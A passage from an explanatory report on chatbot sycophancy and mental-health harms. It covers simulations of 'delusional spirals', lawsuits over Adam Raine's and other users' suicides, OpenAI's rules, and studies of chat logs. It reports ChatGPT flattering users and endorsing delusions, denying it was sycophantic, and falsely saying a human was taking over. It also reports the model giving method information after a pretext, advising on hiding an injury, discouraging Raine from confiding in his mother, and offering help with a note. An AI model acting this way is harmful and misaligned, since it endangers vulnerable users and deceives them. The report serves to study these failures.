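In the simulations, the simulated user starts with 50% confidence in the false answer. Each round has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, so one message changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. To get there, she must receive 12 more messages for the false answer than for the true one, because 99% confidence means odds of 99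 to 1 and 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130.

They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy (π). An impartial chatbot almost never produced a spiral. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where the user ends up certain of whichever answer she favoured early on. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite a study that measured sycophancy at 50 to 70% across leading models.

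The researchers also tested a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of inaccuracy. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero. If all its claims are random, the standard random-walk formula gives a spiral rate of about 23% in 100 rounds, less than half the rate for a completely sycophantic chatbot. Random errors often cancel out, but a sycophantic chatbot's errors follow the user's belief, so any lean toward the false answer tends to grow.

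### Why true statements are not enough

Chandra and colleagues tested one possible remedy, a "factual" sycophant that can choose among true pieces of evidence but cannot make any up. In their example, a user has doubts about the flu shot on a day with two headlines. One reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction. The factual sycophant mentions only the allergic reaction. That headline is accurate, but the user doesn't know that the chatbot left out the study.

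In the simulation, an impartial chatbot mentions evidence for the false answer 40% of the time. A factual sycophant selects evidence that agrees with the user. If she has just voiced the false answer, it can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence does, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If she voices the true answer, it can support her 84% of the time and mentions evidence for the false answer the other 16%.

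If p is her belief in the false answer, the chance that the next message supports it is 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p), which exceeds one half when p is above about 71%. The conversation tends to move her belief towards the truth when p is below that threshold and further from it when p is above, even if the chatbot never says anything false. An unlucky run of headlines is enough to push some users past the threshold.

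Solving the same equations with no limit on conversation length gives the approximate chance that a user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false answer. These figures are upper limits for the simulated conversations, which stopped after 100 rounds.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot restricted to true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
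| 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness reduces the risk considerably, but a truthful chatbot that is highly sycophantic still poses many times the risk of an impartial one. A chatbot that cites genuine sources could therefore still mislead a user who never learns which sources it left out. ChatGPT's reply to Brooks about a new layer of mathematics was similar. It was defensible as a conditional statement, but it omitted every reason to think the condition was false.

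### Warning the user

The second remedy in the paper is to tell users that chatbots flatter. In this version, the user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its messages, but not how often it flatters. After each message, she revises both her belief about the fact and her estimate of how often the chatbot flatters. If the replies keep matching her opinions, she infers that the chatbot is flattering her and gives its evidence less weight.

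Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy (π), but they did not disappear. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, the rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upwards because extreme flattery is easy to detect. When the chatbot is moderately sycophantic, the user correctly concludes that it is sometimes informative and keeps learning from it, but she cannot tell which messages to discard.

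When the two remedies were combined, spirals were still rarer than among users without the warning. Unexpectedly, though, a sycophantic chatbot limited to facts did more damage to warned users than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. Like fabrications, the crude flattery of the April 2025 update was easy to notice.

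The transcripts fit this result. Chandra and colleagues note that both Torres and Brooks came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The informed user in the model never asks the chatbot whether it is flattering her, whereas Brooks did ask, and his chatbot denied it. A general warning about flattery would have been more useful to him if it had also told him to ask someone else.

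### What the model leaves out

The paper's title refers to ideal Bayesians, but the user without a warning starts with the false belief that the chatbot is impartial and reasons perfectly from there. Chandra and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is too strong as a general claim, because a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot will do better than this user. The results do support the narrower claim that careful reasoning does not protect someone who misjudges the source.

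The percentages are not forecasts either. In the 60% row of the table, about a third of simulated trusting users become certain of something false after a long conversation about it, but these users begin undecided and hear only from the chatbot. Few real people start out thinking they are as likely as not to be a prophet, and most also hear from colleagues, relatives and the news. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates without changing the overall pattern.

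The model also fails to capture how delusions resist contrary evidence, because a Bayesian's belief always responds to it. The model therefore describes how someone becomes confident, and it fits Brooks fairly well, because his certainty began to weaken when Gemini disagreed. It fits Soelberg less well, because he had been unwell for years before he turned to ChatGPT. It also allows the chatbot only two answers, so it cannot represent the allegation that ChatGPT introduced new suspicions to Soelberg.

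The model also leaves out sleep, mood and attachment. Dohnány and colleagues' paper for *Nature Mental Health* describes a broader loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's own biases reinforce false beliefs, while the user grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people. Isolation matters even within the simpler model, because it removes evidence that the chatbot did not select. Brooks's brother had offered him such evidence, and ChatGPT explained to Brooks why he could disregard it.

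## Adam Raine and other users who discussed suicide with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, told ChatGPT explicitly that he wanted to die. He reported several suicide attempts, sent photographs of his injuries and named a date. The danger was more obvious than in the cases of Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to confirm beliefs that a stranger might have taken for an odd theory or a family quarrel. Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update it later withdrew because it made ChatGPT too flattering, so the update played no part in his death.

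Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC, quotes his chats at length in the *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objects that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

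### From homework to confidences

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. In October he used it to study California's driving rules and asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school. Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and he felt nothing, it told him that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself.

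The complaint faults these replies for not suggesting a mental health professional. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since a kind teacher might have said similar things to a grieving teenager. Raine also told ChatGPT that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded. A counsellor would have wanted to remember that and return to it later.

In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of. It added that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". This may accurately describe how some people feel, but it made the thought of suicide sound like a way of coping. The passage quoted in the complaint contains no question about whether he was safe.

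When Raine said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, whereas it had "seen it all". According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory feature recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". By March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

### Warnings and encouragement in the same weeks

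The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had begun discussing suicide methods with Raine by January 2025, sometimes including crisis resources in detailed answers. It still responded well at times. When he asked on 10 March whether it would consider him suicidal, it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation, meaning persistent thoughts of suicide. When he said he had come close to acting, it answered that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to".

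Eleven days later he asked a specific question about a method. ChatGPT first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but answered in detail once he gave a harmless reason for asking. His lawyers say ChatGPT's previous reply had suggested this reason. He attempted suicide within hours. The complaint describes this as the first of four attempts in two weeks.

| Dates in 2025 | Replies that recognised danger or pointed to help | Replies that validated or assisted him |
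|---|---|---|
| 21–22 March | Gave crisis resources when he asked about a method | Answered after he gave a harmless reason; after the attempt, told him that following through was not weakness |
| 24 March | Said it was sorry he felt this way | Told him how to hide an injury; said it would not try to talk him out of his feelings |
| 27 March | Warned that he could still die from what he had done, and suggested medical attention | Hours later, called it "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother for now |
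| 4–7 April | Gave first-aid advice and suggested medical attention | Admired his plan as if it were a piece of writing; said his choice of date made "complete sense" |
| 10–11 April | Asked him to talk before he did anything final | Offered to help with a suicide note; assessed his preparations |

The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these excerpts for the complaint, so the table cannot show how often ChatGPT gave each kind of reply. It does show that ChatGPT was still giving warnings when it began giving encouragement.

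On 24 March Raine wrote that he had leaned towards his mother so that she would notice the injury, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT called the injury proof that his pain was invisible to "the one person who should be paying attention", and told him, "You're not invisible to me." This reply validated a belief about his mother as well as a feeling, though ChatGPT had no way to check whether the belief was true. It could have acknowledged how much her silence hurt, pointed out that she might not have seen the injury, and helped him find the words to tell her that evening.

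Three days later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Asking a suicidal person not to leave something dangerous out could be sensible advice, but only if the next step is to tell somebody.

Simple agreement does not explain this reply, because a chatbot that merely went along with Raine's latest wish would have supported his request to be stopped. Bowen Wan's chatbot similarly turned her away from the more cautious option she had raised. One possible explanation is that training favoured replies that sound intimate and devoted, which users tend to like, and that offering to be Raine's confidant fitted this style better than sending him to his mother. No experiment on these chats has tested that.

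### The last night

Raine told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done anything wrong, and said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his survival, then offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint's summary dates this exchange to five days before his death, but its detailed account dates it to the early hours of 10 April.

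That night, according to the complaint, ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them, although they had discussed drinking in connection with suicide a few days before. At 4:33 a.m. he sent a photograph of what he had prepared, with a question that made its purpose clear. ChatGPT assessed it technically and offered to help improve it. When he confirmed the purpose, ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." It mentioned that he had set a date in August, told him he wanted to die because he was tired, not because he was weak, and asked him to keep talking. His mother found him a few hours later.

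If these quotations are accurate, ChatGPT helped with overt harm. It gave Raine information about methods, advised him on concealing an injury, offered help with a note and gave feedback on his preparations. The harm was visible in what he asked or in the messages just before. ChatGPT also recognised what he meant and told him so. OpenAI's public statement objects to how the lawyers selected the excerpts but does not deny that ChatGPT wrote them.

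ChatGPT did refuse other requests from Raine, such as one for an image of a famous person, which it said did not comply with its content policy. It seems to have failed differently on his technical questions than on his confessions. It validated what he said about his mother and his pain, while its technical replies read like ordinary help with a practical problem. Those replies resemble the notes about Tylenol in Chen and colleagues' study, which models wrote on request even though they had the knowledge to recognize what was wrong.

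### More than 100 referrals and 377 flags

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, which matches his own words in the complaint. It also said he had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his repeated attempts to reach out. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam, for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work.

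According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But the system scored the final photograph at 0% for self-harm risk.

Both sides' totals can be correct. If ChatGPT made 110 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, another 267 flagged messages would still have received no referral. A single reply can also give a crisis-line number and then answer a question about a method, so it would count in both OpenAI's total and the family's examples.

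OpenAI's figure measures how often ChatGPT discouraged Raine, while the family's most serious allegations concern how much it helped him. These need to be measured separately, because frequent discouragement cannot make up for dangerous information that a person needs only once.

In a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Adam Raine's father describes seeing helpline messages "again and again", particularly when his son asked for specific information about methods. We would expect this if ChatGPT had learned to add referrals to certain kinds of question. It may have been less likely to add them when Adam wrote about his mother or his plans for a letter, although those messages also showed that he needed help from another person.

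Some of the other counts are less useful than they look. The complaint stresses that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. But ChatGPT writes longer messages than most users, and its total includes every mention of a suicide hotline. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* gives The Washington Post's count of 74 suicide warnings, based on data from the family's lawyers. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, perhaps because advice to talk to a friend counts as a referral but not as a warning.

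The complaint presents the moderation scores as something OpenAI recorded while Raine was typing. How the lawyers obtained them is unclear, and they may have been produced later, since OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, who can use it to score old messages. If so, the scores don't establish what the company knew at the time, but they still show that OpenAI's own technology could detect the danger in hundreds of messages.

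The 0% score is a different kind of failure. The classifier could have triggered a block, but it missed the danger. The photograph showed an object with an innocent use, so a classifier that scored it without the conversation might find nothing wrong. ChatGPT had the conversation and recognized the danger, but it kept helping.

### What the rules said

The family argues that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, describes three stages: a 2022 rule to refuse, a May 2024 instruction not to leave the conversation, and the removal of self-harm from the list of disallowed content in February 2025. The published documents support parts of this history but contradict its most damaging claims.

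OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines say that when a user requests inappropriate content, the assistant should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Fortune (2023) described the same instruction. Inappropriate content includes content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. This is narrower than the complaint's interpretation, a ban on any discussion of suicide, because a teenager who says he feels hopeless has not requested such content. OpenAI has said that from early 2023 it trained its models to respond to such users with empathy, so the policy of flat refusal may have ended well before May 2024.

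The first Model Spec, which OpenAI published on 8 May 2024, tells the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. It also says that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and gives a request for suicide methods as an example of a request to refuse. This ban is a rule, so it takes priority over staying in the conversation, which is only a default. The family's lawyers reverse that order, calling staying engaged the primary directive and the ban secondary.

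The date also weakens the claim that the new wording changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched five days later. OpenAI wrote in the Spec that it had not yet used the document in its current form. But its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that the draft reflected existing documentation, so the instruction to stay may have shaped training before OpenAI published it. Internal training guidelines would be better evidence of this than the public text.

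As the family says, OpenAI (2025) created a section on disallowed content in the February 2025 version that leaves out self-harm. Self-harm appears instead under "Take extra care in risky situations", which the lawyers summarize as downgrading the ban to a request to take care. But that section keeps the sentence forbidding the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm, still tells it to refuse requests for methods, and gives the ban "platform" authority, the same level as the ban on bomb-making instructions. Ostrovsky (2025) also noted in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the prohibition remained.

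Many of the alleged replies broke the rules in force when ChatGPT wrote them. Under the February text, the assistant was to avoid normalising harmful behaviour and always advise immediate help when a user was in imminent danger. Assessing a suicidal boy's preparations breaks the ban on enabling self-harm in either version. The evidence therefore points more to a failure to make the model follow its rules than to permissive rules.

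The family has a stronger argument against another instruction. In the complaint, they object that the Spec told ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users to clarify theirs. The first version of the Spec encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The February version, in its section on illicit behaviour, says the assistant should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI did not write that rule for conversations about suicide, but a model trained to give people the benefit of the doubt might also do so there, and accept a harmless explanation from someone who had described suicidal thoughts 11 days earlier.

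The lawyers also connect the February change to Raine's use of ChatGPT. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them containing self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17% of them containing it. These figures cannot show that the new wording caused the increase, because he was also becoming more ill, and publishing a document does not by itself change a model. They are also hard to reconcile with the complaint's count of "over 20" flagged messages a week, since 17% of 300 is about 50 messages a day. The two counts may use different definitions, or 300 may have been the total on his busiest day.

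### Why clinicians would not want a flat refusal

Edelson told Ostrovsky that the rules contradicted each other because they required ChatGPT to keep the conversation going but not to encourage self-harm. Crisis-line volunteers do both every day, keeping callers talking and asking directly about suicide without explaining how to do it. In the United States, anyone can reach a crisis line by calling or texting 988.

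There are strong clinical reasons for a chatbot to continue a conversation about suicide. Research has generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts does not make them more likely to act on those thoughts. Many people test a listener with a vague remark before they say anything serious, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" may discourage them from saying more. Raine told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. If it had ended the conversation at his first disclosure in December, he might have told a person instead, or he might have told nobody.

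OpenAI still says that ChatGPT can offer a supportive space and guide people towards friends, family or professionals. Some clinicians disagree. The complaint cites a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that a chatbot respond immediately to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct the person to someone they trust or to 988. This reply is less abrupt than the 2022 refusal, and it would have contradicted the impression ChatGPT gave Raine that it was the one who truly saw him.

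A crisis line volunteer can consult a supervisor or send an ambulance, and the call ends, usually with a plan for the next few hours. ChatGPT talked to Raine for nearly four hours a day and could not hand him over to anyone. Continuing the conversation is good care when it leads to help from another person, but for Raine it became a substitute for that help. A better rule would have kept ChatGPT talking but required every reply after his first attempt to steer him towards a parent, a doctor or a crisis counsellor. It would also have prohibited information about suicide methods, whatever reason he gave.

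### OpenAI's explanation, and what it leaves out

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in a statement that parts of its safety training may degrade in long conversations, but it did not explain why. One likely cause is that after hundreds of messages, most of the context is the model's own warm and compliant writing, and the model tends to continue in the same style. Another is that developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on short exchanges. The complaint cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o scored 100% for withholding self-harm instructions on single prompts and 73.5% in longer dialogues.

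Even if safeguards never degraded, they would be more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation than in a short one. Suppose a model handles each dangerous message correctly 99% of the time and failures are independent. Over 100 such messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If reliability falls to 95% for the last 50 messages, the chance rises to about 95%. In practice, a bad reply stays in the context and makes the next one more likely, so failures are not independent. A failure rate that looks small in single-message tests can therefore be serious for someone who talks to the chatbot every night.

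The Raines' lawyers use OpenAI's admission as evidence that the company knew of a defect, but they also call it a distraction. They say that in the logs, ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If so, gradual degradation explains only part of what happened. It also fits poorly with the replies of late March, when ChatGPT gave a referral and dropped it within a few messages. That looks more like a refusal that a user could talk ChatGPT out of, which is what Sam Nelson's family alleges about drugs.

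OpenAI also wrote that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It has since described work on recognising risks that become clear only across separate conversations. Raine's case suggests that more information is not enough by itself, since on the last night ChatGPT recalled the date he had set and still helped him.

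The company also said in its August statement that it was considering letting users choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. This comes closer to what Raine needed, because he had wanted someone to find out and stop him. A message to a relative he had named in calmer weeks might have achieved that without relying on the model to say the right thing. But he would have had to sign up, and a teenager who hides his distress may not.

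OpenAI also promised parental controls and introduced them within weeks of the lawsuit. Raine's parents object in their complaint that the controls are optional and that parents must find and activate them. They thought he was using ChatGPT for school, so they would have had little reason to look for such controls.

### The RAND study of single questions

On the same day as the lawsuit and OpenAI's statement, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tested chatbots in a much simpler setting. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded the study. Fortune (2025) reported that it found a need for "further refinement" in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

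Ryan McBain, who led the study, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated how much an answer to each question could help someone harm themselves, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. A request for instructions, for example, carries much more risk than a question about national suicide statistics. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times, producing 9,000 replies, and recorded whether it answered directly or declined and redirected the user.

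- **Very low risk:** ChatGPT and Claude answered directly every time. Gemini often declined, even when the question was about basic statistics.
- **Low, medium and high risk:** The chatbots did not reliably distinguish these levels, and were about as likely to answer as at the lowest level. For high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.
- **Very high risk:** None of the three ever answered directly.

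ChatGPT responded to the most dangerous questions as OpenAI's training intended. But if the complaint quotes the transcripts accurately, it gave Raine the kind of help that it withheld every time the researchers asked for it without any earlier conversation. The most obvious difference is that Raine had talked with ChatGPT for months, though the researchers may also have tested a different version of the model.

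The results for the middle risk levels suggest that long conversations don't explain every failure. ChatGPT answered most high-risk questions in its first reply, before a long exchange could have weakened its safety training. Clinicians saw danger in these questions, but the wording was often factual, and a student or nurse might ask the same thing, so a direct answer is not always wrong. The chatbots lacked a response between answering and declining, such as asking why the person wanted to know.

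The study could not detect most of what went wrong for Raine because it recorded whether a chatbot answered a question, not whether it encouraged secrecy or praised a plan. Many of his worst exchanges also began with a statement rather than a question. Gemini would look safest on the high-risk questions, although refusing to give a bereaved parent a published statistic does not clearly make a chatbot better at caring for people.

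### Zane Shamblin and Austin Gordon

Lawsuits over the deaths of two adults make related allegations. A California court has since combined several such cases into one coordinated proceeding. Zane Shamblin, a Texas student, also first used ChatGPT for homework, according to PolitiFact. He was 23 and had just finished a master's degree when he died in July 2025, after talking to ChatGPT for hours in his parked car. His parents sued that November.

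Shamblin repeatedly told ChatGPT that night that he was going to kill himself. His parents allege that it kept him company and affirmed his decision, and that it gave him a crisis-line number only after more than four hours. At one point it told him that a person was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether that was possible, it said that it was not. Brooks's chatbot had also made false claims about human help, but Shamblin was in immediate danger, and his question suggests that he might have accepted the help.

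His case involves less technical help than Raine's. He had already made his preparations, and the allegations are mostly that ChatGPT validated a plan he stated openly. That is still overt harm, because the danger was obvious from his messages. A rule against giving out methods would not have changed much. ChatGPT needed to oppose the plan and keep asking him to call someone, even when he declined.

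Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man in Colorado, died in the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI had admitted the weakness in long conversations. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT described death to him as peaceful and turned a favourite childhood book into a lullaby about suicide. By her account, he had told it that he wanted to live. He had also read about Raine's death and raised it with ChatGPT, which cast doubt on the story.

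A lullaby contains no instructions, so a safeguard that looks only for suicide methods would miss it. Christian Faith Madison's family makes a similar allegation about the religious texts that ChatGPT compiled for her. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly turned a person's thoughts about death into a finished, comforting text, which may make those thoughts harder to question than an argument would.

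OpenAI called Shamblin's death heartbreaking and Gordon's very tragic. In both cases it said it was reviewing the filings, and it described its safety training in much the same words as in the Soelberg case. The parental controls it introduced after the Raine lawsuit would not have applied to either man.

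## What 19 users' full chat logs show

Legal complaints don't provide complete chat logs, which are needed to count how often a chatbot warned its users and how often it encouraged them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and classified all 391,562 messages. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

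### Collecting and labelling the logs

Many of the users belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Others had appeared in widely read news stories about chatbots and delusions. Allan Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants. The study is therefore not wholly independent confirmation of the cases that were already public.

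Nine of the logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They had too little data to compare it with GPT-5, though GPT-5's messages also contained flattery and delusional claims.

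One person supplied 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, while five people supplied a single conversation each. For most rates, the researchers averaged across users, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as someone with 121,415. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages when averaged across users, but in about 21% of all chatbot messages pooled, because some of the heaviest users had romantic conversations.

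The researchers wrote 28 codes, 18 describing chatbot messages and 10 describing user messages. A language model read each message along with the few before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each code. Only scores at or above a cutoff, usually 7 or 9, counted as matches.

To check these labels, the team took 10 matching messages and 10 random ones for each code, 560 in all, and three of the paper's authors judged each message. The model agreed with the majority in 77.9% of cases. Some agreement happens by luck, and given how often each side said yes, chance alone would produce about 48.9%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the model covered:

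(0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.566

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human judges also found the questions hard, reaching only 0.613 among themselves on a similar scale, and the model did nearly as well. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It wrongly flagged 116 messages, and missed 8 of the 191 that the human majority marked as matches. Among the randomly chosen messages, it flagged 49 and people flagged 25. Most of the study's rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

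The way ChatGPT stores conversations may also have biased the results. When a user regenerates a reply, the export keeps both versions, and the researchers had to follow one branch, normally the one the user ended on. If someone regenerated a refusal until the chatbot agreed, the analysis would have left out the refusal.

### Flattery, grand claims and sentience

The reliability of the labels varied so much between codes that the rates are best read beside the results of the check.

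| What the chatbot's message did | Average rate across users | Flagged messages in the check that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
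| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The figure for sentience is the most reliable in the table, because people rarely disagree about how to label a message like one chatbot's "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. The human judges barely agreed on which messages qualified, presumably because there is no clear line between ordinary enthusiasm and telling someone that they have changed history.

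In the appendix to Moore and colleagues' paper, praise is far more common than restating the user's words, although they call restating the most common form of sycophancy. Restating may not be sycophancy at all, since counsellors do it to check that they have understood. The researchers were concerned about a pattern they often saw, in which the chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it and told the user that it was unique and had enormous implications.

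The paper gives two figures for sycophancy of any kind, more than 70% and more than 80% of chatbot messages. Both are compatible with the appendix, which reports praise in 65% of messages but lists each code separately, even though one message can match several. It would not explain the gap if the main text counted claims of a unique connection as sycophancy while the appendix filed them under relationships. Those claims appear in only 7.7% of messages on average, so they could not add ten points even if none of them came with praise. The researchers give only "more than 70%" in a later summary that cites the published conference version, so that figure is safer to use.

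More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, a broad category that includes mystical themes and false claims by the chatbot about its own abilities. Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages, about half the rate at which chatbots endorsed them. This doesn't show that the chatbots started the delusions, since chatbot messages tend to be longer and are therefore more likely to contain a matching sentence.

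None of these rates has a comparison group. GPT-4o might have praised users 65% of the time in conversations about spreadsheets too. The figures show that people who came to harm received a lot of flattery, but not that they received more than other users.

### Affection and longer conversations

All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and all treated it as sentient at some point. The paper says in one passage that all 19 expressed romantic interest and in another that 15 did. According to the appendix, 15 users did so in at least five messages, which may explain the difference. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high.

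The researchers then asked whether such messages went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message matches the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point (e^β₁ > 2). They also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

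The ratio mainly reflects that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, because the equation compares messages at the same relative position. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation always has 100 messages after it, regardless of its content. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether a particular declaration of love prolonged a conversation.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it. Something else, such as loneliness or a manic episode, may lead a person both to talk all night and to fall in love with the chatbot. The comparison also includes short practical exchanges, which would have ended quickly anyway (half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer).

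An experiment could separate these possibilities, but Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. They instead analysed the order of messages in the same users' logs. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's later ones, and predicted the chatbot's own later ones even better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with length, though a hidden cause could still affect both sides of the conversation.

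Chatbot companies often say they do not optimise their products for time spent, and these logs contain no evidence that they do. Training chatbots on users' approval could make their replies affectionate even if no one set out to make conversations longer.

### Replies to suicidal messages

The language model flagged 81 user messages as expressing an intention or wish to die or self-harm. Two researchers read all of them and kept 69. They then looked at the three messages after each one, normally a chatbot reply, another user message and a second chatbot reply.

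| Within the next three messages, the chatbot | Published rate | Approximate number of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% | 47 |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% | 40 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 |

The published rates differ slightly from simple proportions because the researchers added two imaginary cases at the background rate to make estimates from few messages more stable. Undoing that adjustment gives the whole numbers in the last column.

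The rates add up to more than 100% because a single reply can match several codes, and because a chatbot can discourage self-harm in its first reply and encourage it in the second. The researchers' codebook uses the same sentence, a plea not to sit alone with thoughts of self-harm, as an example of both acknowledging feelings and discouraging self-harm. At least 18 of the 69 messages must have received both acknowledgement and discouragement, since the two counts, 47 and 40, add up to 87.

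About 29 messages drew no discouragement within the window. These users had said explicitly that they wanted to die or hurt themselves, so the danger was clearer than when Sewell Setzer wrote metaphorically of coming home. In somewhere between 7 and 29 cases, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain but did not discourage self-harm. Acknowledging pain is good practice, and Moore and colleagues count it as an appropriate response, but it is incomplete without any attempt to protect the person. Some of these chatbots may have offered help a few messages later, which the window would miss.

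The 9.9% figure needs the most caution because it rests on about seven cases. When people checked 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm, they confirmed only 3. One of the doubtful ones was a mystical passage about resurrection that did not clearly concern the user's own death. The researchers reviewed every suicidal message from users by hand, but not the chatbots' replies. If the same share of the seven flagged replies were correct, the true number would be about two. The share is probably higher here, because a reply to an explicit statement about suicide is easier to interpret.

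The window could also cause an undercount. Across all the logs, the model flagged 106 chatbot messages as facilitating self-harm, and seven short windows can contain only a few of them. Even if most of the rest are false alarms, the chatbots may sometimes have encouraged self-harm when the user had not just mentioned suicide.

The code for facilitating self-harm is also narrow. The codebook excludes drug and alcohol use unless it is explicitly connected to suicide or self-harm. For example, it does not count a reply telling a user that they are legally free to stop taking medication unless a court has ordered it. That is reasonable for labelling, since the reply may be correct, but the replies to Bowen Wan about her epilepsy medicine or to Sam Nelson about sedatives would probably not have counted either. ChatGPT's "I am so proud of you" to the user who had stopped their medication would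 have counted as praise.

### Why violence met less resistance

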